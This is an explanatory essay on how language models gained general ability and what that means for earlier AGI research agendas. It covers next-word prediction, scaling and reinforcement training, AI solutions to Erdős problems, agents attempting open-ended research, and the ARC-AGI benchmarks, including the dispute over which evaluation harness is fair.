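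This is a good defence of the tests. Anyone who wants a system to do most paid work has to care about what people can do, because people designed the jobs. It is a weaker defence of the method for finding questions, since a list of human abilities leaves out problems that people don't have. Adams and colleagues changed one of Laird and Wray's requirements so that a system could alter its own structure dramatically over time, as long as it made the changes itself. People can't do this to their brains. The roadmap's section on motivation covers setting subgoals, waiting for rewards and altruism, but it doesn't cover whether a system that rebuilds itself will keep the same goals.

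## How language models gained broad ability from one well-posed training task

Adams and colleagues based their map of human-level intelligence on child development, but the broadest AI systems built since then gained their abilities differently. A language model is a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next in a piece of text. Its makers first train it to do only this, and many of the abilities people use it for, such as translating and programming, began with that training. Language models are therefore an awkward case for the agendas of the 2000s, whose authors mostly doubted that work on a single measurable task could lead to general intelligence.

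### Predicting the next word

Suppose a model has read "Ben gave Izabela the ball, so the person who has it now is". It gives "Ben" a probability of 0.5 and "Izabela" a probability of 0.25, and divides the rest among all the other words it knows. The next word in the text turns out to be "Izabela". The model's penalty, which researchers call the loss, is:

loss in bits = log₂(1 ÷ probability of the word that came next)

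Here this is log₂(4), or 2 bits, the same as the uncertainty of someone choosing among four equally likely words. A probability of 0.5 would have cost 1 bit, 0.9 would have cost about 0.15 bits, and 0.01 about 6.6 bits. If the model gives the next three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 1, the four words together cost 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6 bits, an average of 1.5 bits per word. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

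Training repeats the following steps over an enormous amount of text:

1. The model reads the beginning of a passage and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The training program checks which token actually came next and calculates the loss.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. In the example, it pushes the score of "Izabela" up with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the model had already given "Izabela" 0.99, the strength would have been only 0.01.

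Language models can train on text that nobody has labeled, because every page already contains the answers to its own prediction problems. MNIST's makers, by contrast, needed a correct label for each of 60,000 training digits.

The model can reduce its loss on sentences like this by learning that after X gives Y to Z, Z has Y. Goertzel's Novamente needed this rule to work out who had the red ball. The model could also learn a cruder trick, such as picking the second name in the sentence, which would fail if Izabela gave the ball back. A low loss doesn't show which of these it has learned.

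Next-word prediction is an almost perfectly well-posed task. Anyone can calculate which of two models better predicts text held back from training. But nobody knows what score would count as solving the task, because human writing is not completely predictable. In 1951, Claude Shannon used volunteers' letter-by-letter guesses to estimate that an ideal predictor of English text would still face between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty per letter. Solomonoff induction is a similar ideal for prediction in general, though no computer can carry it out.

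### From prediction to general use

For decades, engineers used language models as components of other systems, for example to help a speech recogniser choose between two phrases that sound alike. In 2019, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-2 on tasks they hadn't trained it to do. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the text of about 8 million web pages. Web pages contain translations, summaries, and questions with answers, so a model that predicts them well has to be able to do a little of each. When the researchers added "TL;DR:", which often comes before a summary online, to the end of a news article, GPT-2 wrote a summary. By the usual measure, its summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article.

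GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. A user could type a few examples of a task, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern. It answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test correctly, while a version with 13 billion parameters managed about half. Unlike the researchers in Yudkowsky's story, who collect sums one by one because they have never heard of binary addition, GPT-3 probably did more than memorise sums. OpenAI found fewer than 1% of the test's three-digit additions in the training text. But GPT-3 got only about a quarter of the four-digit additions right, so it hadn't reliably learned the general rule.

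OpenAI built such a large model partly because Jared Kaplan and colleagues there had found that the loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%. Later researchers revised the estimate of the best balance between model size and data. A company could use these curves to predict the loss of a model it had not yet built, but not which new abilities the model would have.

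A model trained only to predict text is hard to use, because it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI added further training. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate and ranked some of the model's answers. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and the model was then trained to produce answers that this network scored highly. Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year, used a similar method.

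From 2024, developers also rewarded models for solving mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer could check. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training had raised one model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest from about 16% to 71%. The model learned to write out its working at length before it answered.

Language models therefore became generally useful through several training goals, starting with next-word prediction. The later stages depend on it, because a network with random parameters would almost never produce a correct proof or program to reward. Developers also had to choose the training text, and someone had to think of rewarding long chains of reasoning, neither of which followed from the goal of predicting the next word.

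### What became of the questions from the 2000s

Some questions on the lists from the 2000s now have answers. For others, the builders of language models achieved the relevant ability without answering the question.

| Question | Who asked it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Must a system learn language for itself, or does it need help? | Goertzel, 2008 | Answered: it can learn from text, given enough of it |
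| Must people enter common sense by hand? | Cyc's designers, who thought so; Voss, who did not | Answered: no |
| How does the system parse a phrase like "laptop computer parts"? | Goertzel, 2002 | Bypassed: nobody writes a parser |
| How does it represent concepts? | Goertzel, 2002 | Bypassed: training determines this, and researchers study the result afterwards |
| What must a world be like for an AGI to develop in it? | Goertzel, 2008 | Bypassed: the models learned from what people wrote about their own world |
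| What should the system forget? | Goertzel, 2002; Wang | Remains |
| Which parameters should keep changing during use? | Goertzel, 2002 | Remains |
| Will its goals survive when it rewrites itself? | Singularity Institute, 2007 | Remains |
| How does it create fundamentally new ideas? | Goertzel, 2002 | Remains |

The slide in Flickr's *3. Must an AGI wholly learn language* listed statistical language processing as one alternative to learning language entirely. Language models turned out to combine the two. They process language statistically, and they learn it almost entirely by themselves. Even their list of tokens usually comes from a program that counts which sequences of letters are common.

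This answer does not apply to how children learn. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need over 20,000 years to hear as much language as GPT-3 was trained on. Whether a system can learn language from as little as a child hears is a different question, closer to the reading scenario that Adams and colleagues described.

According to the Cyc project's description, quoted in Wang's online introduction, the team believed a general AI would need vast amounts of common-sense knowledge and expected to encode at least a million facts about subjects from weather to politics. By 2002 Cyc had reached a million facts but still lacked a robust understanding of ordinary language. Language models got much of the same knowledge from text that people had written for other reasons.

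This supports Voss's objection to loading facts by hand but counts against his plan to leave language until later. The web also turned out to be a messy version of the simple-English database Goertzel wanted. The evidence is less clear on whether meaning requires a body. In 2004 Goertzel traced words such as "above" and "through" back to perception and movement, yet models that have never moved anything use these words competently. Those who think meaning does require a body can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, and that the models depend on their experience.

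Prediction appears twice in Goertzel's 2002 list of 139 items, once as a type of reasoning, with the example "I expect that I will run much faster on the new computer", and once as a special process for judging future situations. In both places it is one ability among many, and no item mentions the possibility that a system might acquire most of the others by learning to predict well.

However, one question on the list fits language models well. Goertzel asked how many of a system's parameters its makers could set once for its whole lifetime, and how many would have to adapt during use. Training set all 175 billion of GPT-3's parameters, and they stayed fixed afterwards. A user could teach it a new word in one conversation, but it would not recognise the word in the next. Developers now let models keep notes and search old conversations. Continual learning, in which the system itself keeps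 changing with experience, became a central aim of later agendas.

### Can intelligence be assembled from small parts?

Goertzel described one of the field's basic disputes in an interview published on the website Machines Like Us (Nason, 2007, *Ben Goertzel*). He reported that Marvin Minsky and the computer designer Danny Hillis thought that "intelligence is a lot of little things", which he took to mean that researchers could solve many small problems with narrow AI and then piece the solutions together. Goertzel didn't think this would work, because he regarded narrow AI and AGI as qualitatively different problems.

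This is a second-hand account, and it makes Minsky's position sound simpler than it was. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argued that a mind consists of many small processes, each mindless by itself, but he also cared about how they work together. He complained about "dumb specialists" in 2000, so he probably did not think that adding more of them was enough.

Language models don't fit either side well. Nobody made them by joining a translator, a summariser and a programming tool together, so they don't show that assembling narrow systems works. But the method came from narrow AI. Engineers had spent years improving next-word prediction to make speech recognisers more accurate, which is the kind of work Goertzel thought would not lead to general intelligence.

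In the same interview, Goertzel explained why he expected AGI to need an integrated design. Novamente used three main algorithms, one for reasoning with uncertainty, one for learning programs, and one for deciding what deserves attention. He thought each could in principle produce a thinking machine by itself, but that with realistic computing power, each would run into a combinatorial explosion unless it was combined with the others. He also said that past AGI projects had failed for conceptual reasons and that hardware would not be the limit.

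The computing power realistically available has grown a lot since then. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would have kept the fastest supercomputer of late 2007 busy for roughly 20 years. Goertzel may have been right that a single general method was hopeless on the machines he had, but wrong that the main thing missing was a better design.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the opposite case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method using far more computation overtakes it. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.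 This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. He wanted people to build in only methods for searching and learning, and let the system discover knowledge for itself.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the successes Sutton cited still relied on a lot of human ingenuity. For example, people designed the networks that transformed computer vision to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Language models offer some evidence for both views. They use huge amounts of computation and no hand-written grammar, but they also absorb a vast quantity of human knowledge. Sutton said in 2025 that this made it unclear whether they were an instance of his lesson.

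His argument also doesn't address what to make the system learn. A researcher who accepts it knows to choose a method that improves with more computation, but not which task to train it on. Someone could have spent the same computing power on predicting the next frame of a video or winning at Go. Predicting text worked so well because people have written about nearly everything they do, a fact about the data that his argument doesn't cover.

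Goertzel has kept most of his view. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he acknowledged the strengths of language models such as GPT-4 but traced many of their practical weaknesses to missing parts of their basic design. He argued that gradually improving such models was not a viable way to reach human-level AGI with achievable amounts of computing power, although they could be important parts of a larger system. This argument depends heavily on what counts as "achievable", as the 2007 argument did on what counted as "realistic".

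Developers have since moved some way towards his larger system and Minsky's. Agents that now work on research problems combine a language model with a memory, a programming environment and specialised software such as theorem checkers. One general component still decides when to use the others. Wang compared general intelligence to a pair of hands that can pick up tools, which describes this arrangement better than the picture of many equal parts does.

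### Is scaling enough, and has AGI arrived?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) examined the same dispute through a panel and a survey, and published the results in March 2025 in a report with a chapter on AGI (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot, 76% of the 475 people surveyed thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding more computing power and data to current models would produce AGI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticised the vast investment in scaling because there had been no comparable effort to understand the systems.

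The survey is weaker evidence about AI than its headline number makes it seem. The Decoder reported that 67% of respondents were academics and 53% were in North America, so they did not represent the people who train the largest models. The question covered all current AI approaches, not only language models, and it's unclear what would count as scaling them. DeepSeek's rewards for correct answers, for example, could count as a new method or as more of the usual training. A respondent who said "unlikely" in 2025 could therefore watch models improve through 2026 and still reasonably claim that new methods had been necessary.

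Some researchers think that the question is already out of date. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, answered yes. The four of them work on philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. They do not rely on one decisive test. They look at increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge each other, and Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises the three levels:

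- **Turing-test level** means basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level** means gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level** means revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They argue that the leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third is unfair because few people reach it.

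This is a good argument against anyone who keeps raising the standard, but it depends on comparing a person and a language model only by their outputs. An olympiad medal is strong evidence of a teenager's wider abilities because we know a lot about what else such teenagers can do. We know much less about what else a medal-winning language model can do, and it may still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation. Critics also point out that people built these models and know the rule that trains them, whereas nobody yet fully understands the human mind. That point is less persuasive because knowing that a model learned by predicting tokens doesn't explain what it learned.

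Part of the disagreement is about what the "G" in AGI means. According to Wang, one group takes it to mean solving all the problems people can solve, and this group tends to see language models as the right path. AIXI's supporters take it to mean solving all computable problems, while Wang takes it to mean being able to *try* any problem that someone can express to the system. He regards announcements that AGI has arrived as personal opinions as long as people disagree about the meaning. He also warns that people who say a system has some ability have often seen only one instance of that ability.

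Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that Wang's warning applies to people too, since an examiner never sees a student solve every problem. Their third level, which concerns scientific breakthroughs, is more useful for deciding what remains open. Breakthroughs depend on both finding worthwhile questions and answering them, and the evidence on these two abilities is now quite different.

### Solving problems that other people chose

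Mathematics has become the clearest test of whether AI systems can answer open research questions, because a computer can check a proof. A person or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, in enough detail for a small program to verify every step. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra, a model it had not yet released, with proofs in Lean. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Paul Erdős's problems, saying that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

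SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that a Lean proof removes the need to trust the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. A claim from October 2025 had shown the need for caution. An OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the main catalogue of those problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

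Bloom then helped to build a stricter test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). He picked 68 problems from the 652 in his catalogue that were still open in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting ones, whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the first results in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any, scoring 3%. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247.

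Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and brought the total to five solved problems. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000 because most of them failed. Astra solved two of the five problems every time it tried and two others only once in three attempts.

Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, its written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized in Lean.

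*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. This count and the 3% score from September do not measure the same thing, since Epoch fixed its budget and published its method, while AI companies had disclosed little about how they got their best results. Still, within two months it was clear that 3% was not a lasting limit on what AI could solve.

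Before any model started work on these problems, Erdős had posed them and Bloom had decided which ones mattered. Epoch AI called this choice highly subjective. For a related collection of open problems, it relied on mathematicians' opinions to separate the more significant from the less significant, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026). Choosing the right problem for the model may sometimes be the most valuable human contribution. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that once people knew which problems Astra had solved, they got older models to solve some of them too. This doesn't show that the older models needed only the question, because knowing that a solution is within reach also helps a great deal.

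### Research without a checker

Most research questions do not come with a formal statement in Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do without one. They used the main questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One question was about which personas language models can take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it can handle.

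Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and extra money for computing. The agents searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the engineering. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. What went wrong came later:

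- **The agents gave up too early.** The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on one approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. One author called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
- **They didn't use their resources.** Both ended with more than half of their model budget unspent, though the instructions encouraged them to use it.
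- **They did not act on criticism.** AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they needed better data or a different idea.

Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators to predict the outcome. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper. Nine of the eleven who answered the engineering question expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors, but the agents did not. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, produced similar failures.

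This is thin evidence for a large claim. It involves only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. None of the runs used Astra. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI progress needs this kind of research and how much comes from raising a known score. Still, the failures they describe are specific, and anyone can check them against the published reviews. But the agents never had to choose a question, because the authors chose it for them.

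The best evidence about choosing questions is OpenAI's account of its own work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents did 3.1 working days of work for every working day of its human staff. But OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

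OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six kinds of research work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning still made up a minimal share. This measure counts tokens, so it probably understates the importance of planning. A decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. The measure also can't show whether agents are bad at setting priorities or whether OpenAI's researchers don't ask them to set any.

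AI may have done better at mathematics than on the rejected papers because proofs can be scored reliably. Developers can reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, but they have no equally reliable signal for a good research question or a well-chosen experiment. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer able to judge research quality could provide that signal and lead to quick progress. In their study, the agents' own AI reviewer correctly never recommended accepting either paper. But because neither paper was good, they could not tell whether the reviewer would recognize good work or simply reject everything.

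## ARC, an open question about generalization turned into a test

Nobody yet has a reliable way to score the quality of research. In 2019, François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, faced a similar problem in measuring generalization, the ability to handle cases unlike those a system learned from. He wrote a definition first, then built a test around it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). AI systems' scores on three versions of the test have since risen from near zero to near perfect, and researchers still disagree about what the scores mean.

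### Skill that money can buy

AI researchers usually compare machines with people by their skill at a particular task, such as a board game. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this does not measure intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can give a system any level of skill. The score then doesn't show how well the system would handle something new.

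He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, his formula gives a system this much credit for a task:

credit = skill reached × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty measures how far the final test goes beyond what the system saw while learning. Chollet averaged the credit over a range of tasks, so a system that can learn only one thing scores poorly.

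Suppose three programs play a new card game, and each ends up winning 80% of its games against the same opponent. Quick and Slow learn by playing. Scripted never learns, because its programmers wrote an expert's strategy into it. The units in the table are invented. The card game has a difficulty of 100, and each game played counts as one unit of experience.

| Program | Built-in knowledge | Games played | Win rate | Credit |
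|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 40 | 80% | 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 |
| Slow | 10 | 49,990 | 80% | 80 ÷ 50,000 = 0.0016 |
| Scripted | 5,000 | 0 | 80% | 80 ÷ 5,000 = 0.016 |

Quick, Slow and Scripted would tie in a ranking by win rate, but the formula gives Quick a thousand times as much credit as Slow. It has to count built-in knowledge because otherwise Scripted, which never learned anything, would look infinitely efficient. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, adds up an agent's rewards without accounting for how much of the agent's ability its designers supplied.

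Chollet defines his units using Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate in general. To make a usable test, he instead tried to keep built-in knowledge and experience small and the same for every test-taker.

### One puzzle

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second. A simple, invented example works like this:

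1. In the first pair, a red shape of five squares is on the left and a blue shape of two squares is on the right. Only the red shape remains in the second grid. The rule could be to keep the red shape, the left one or the larger one.
2. In the second pair, a green shape of three squares is on the left and a red shape of two is on the right. The green shape remains, so the rule is not about red.
3. In the third pair, a single yellow square is on the left and a blue shape of four is on the right. The blue shape remains, so the rule is not about the left side either.
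4. The new grid has an orange shape of three squares above a pink shape of six. The solver should draw the grid with only the pink shape, and every square has to be right.

The solver needs to see a group of squares as one object and to compare sizes. Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to knowledge that is close to innate in people, such as how objects hold together and move, small numbers, and simple geometry. This limit excludes words, facts about the world and symbols learned at school. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little. The organisers also keep a set of test puzzles hidden, as in the common task framework.

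ARC's design cannot control what a system learned before the test. A developer can write a million similar puzzles and train on them, and the score will not reflect this. *PotARCin* (2026) makes this limitation clear by defining "skill acquisition" in ARC as working out one rule from a few demonstrations, not learning that continues over a long time.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Scaling up language models improved results on most other benchmarks but barely helped on the first version of the test, now called ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, which took far more resources to develop, scored 5% four years later. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University reported in 2024 that people averaged about 76% on the public training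 puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation puzzles.

In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, an organisation that runs contests on the test and checks companies' scores. That December a preview of OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed.

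The organisers replaced the first version because its best scores had come partly from spending much more on computation, and because the entries in the 2020 contest had together solved about half of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute search. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. People who tried it averaged about 60%, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. Ordinary language models scored 0%, and reasoning models got a few percent.

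The winning entry in the 2025 contest reached 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. It called 2025 the year of the "refinement loop", a method that many of the stronger systems shared:

1. The system proposes a rule, often as a short computer program.
2. It runs the program on the demonstration grids and compares the results with the known answers.
3. It uses the mismatches to revise the rule.
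4. When the rule fits every demonstration, the system applies it to the test grid.

The loop works because an ARC puzzle comes with its own checker, as a proof in Lean does. Open-ended research has no such checker, so success on ARC is weaker evidence of research ability than the word "reasoning" suggests.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. The 2026 contest, whose entries had to run without internet access, ended with four teams above 85%, the threshold for the main prize. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

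*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar scores can differ in cost by more than a thousandfold. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for the rule that best compresses the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. That is over half the 2025 winner's score at less than a five-thousandth of the price, although the winner was tested on hidden puzzles. Ranking systems by accuracy alone would obscure this result, even though it is close to what Chollet's formula was meant to reward.

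### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changed the format completely. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report on the previous contest, says that the older puzzles tested static reasoning, while the new version would also require exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal. The report also gives evidence that models had absorbed the old puzzles. ARC Prize shows models the grids as numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each number.

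The new test consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions. One of them, a maze with guards and moving patrols, requires the player to find out what the controls do, what the guards do and how the patrols move, and then to use all of this to get through. It resembles the video-game scenario in the 2012 roadmap, but with an exact scoring rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule at launch:

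score for a level = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes. ARC Prize also planned to stop an AI after five times the human number of actions. Under that limit, a completed level earns at least 4%, so a total score below 1% means the AI did not finish at least three quarters of the levels, by weight.

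ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some untrained people solved each game, not that every person solved them all. The human baseline at launch in March was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, instead uses the median among those who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. The median is easier to beat, so the March and September comparisons with "the human" may not be quite equivalent.

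When the test launched, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43%, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto wrote that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Also in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

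### What a model may remember between moves

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The choice of harness matters a lot in ARC-AGI-3 because a game can last for hundreds of moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to also keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

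Astra's best runs differed by 37 points. At the same "high" reasoning setting, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness for $40,705 and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter for $18,817. With reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. Keeping track of what it had already worked out evidently mattered more than additional reasoning about each move.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own harness let GPT-5.6 Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The model's overall score with those settings was 38.3%. Since OpenAI called this a tripling, the baseline in its own tests must have been about 13%, not the official 7.8%.

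Chollet responded by separating harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark from general settings that any customer can use, and he considered only the general settings fair, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An earlier experiment with Duke University shows why he made this distinction. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't, so the skill came from the builders, as Scripted's skill at cards came from its programmers.

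ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The later figures below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the December 4 contest results.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games under Standard conditions, which no model had done by early December 2026.

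The Standard harness is the right one for comparing companies, since every model gets the same treatment, but it is less suitable for comparing models with people. The human players did not have to forget their reasoning after each move and rely on written notes, so the adapter's conditions are closer to theirs. However, the human players had no notepad, and a model's record of a game can be far more exact than a person's memory of it.

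Reporters often confused the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had published the comparison itself. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

### How efficient are the new systems?

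Astra plays by building a compact model of each game. Its notes record where things are, what each control does and which steps remain, in a shorthand it makes up as it goes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

ARC Prize found that a leading model either fails to understand a game or, once it understands, plays about as efficiently as people do. Its researchers had thought that an AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than a person to explore them. They could not have discovered how efficiently the model plays with a test that recorded only whether the player won.

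Action counts, however, cover only part of Chollet's formula, because they measure experience inside the game and leave out everything the model learned beforehand. If Slow had spent its first 49,950 games on other card games and only the last 40 on the new one, counting only those 40 would make it look exactly as efficient as Quick. Many of the human players had presumably gained experience beforehand too, by playing video games. Chollet's restriction to near-innate knowledge was meant to make such experience unimportant, but it can't do this if a developer trains a model on thousands of similar games.

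Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this training they have done. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to better logical reasoning. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzles. It improved much less over Opus 4.8 there than on ARC-AGI-3, and only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used. Witness is also just one small benchmark. Because Astra came later, Ning's results cast more doubt on July's scores than on September's.

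The hidden puzzles are also not fully hidden when ARC Prize tests commercial models, because it has to send the "semi-private" set to the companies' computers. Under the strict rule in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, this counts as a leak. Contest entries run offline, which avoids the problem and makes Chen's 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 better evidence than a slightly higher score from a commercial model. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. For an earlier round it had entered a fairly small open model that wrote its own code as it played. ARC Prize reports that hand-crafted tools made that system worse, which is consistent with the ability belonging to the model.

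Efficiency also depends on whether we count actions or money. The semi-private set has 55 games, and Astra's 99.9% score cost about $342 per game. Human players received about $13 per attempted game and another $5 for finishing it, so Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people but at about 19 times the price. ARC Prize calculated that the human cost would be less than a tenth of a cent if we counted only the electricity needed to power a player's brain. Prices have fallen quickly on the older versions of the test, and they may do so here.

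### Did a high score answer the question?

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

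A solved version of ARC can be read as answering part of Chollet's question. In 2019 it was unclear whether a program could work out an unfamiliar rule from three examples, and GPT-3's score of zero suggested that making language models larger would not be enough. Programs can now do this on hidden puzzles, offline, more reliably than the average person. Anyone who believed in 2019 that machines could only repeat patterns from their training data should now be less sure.

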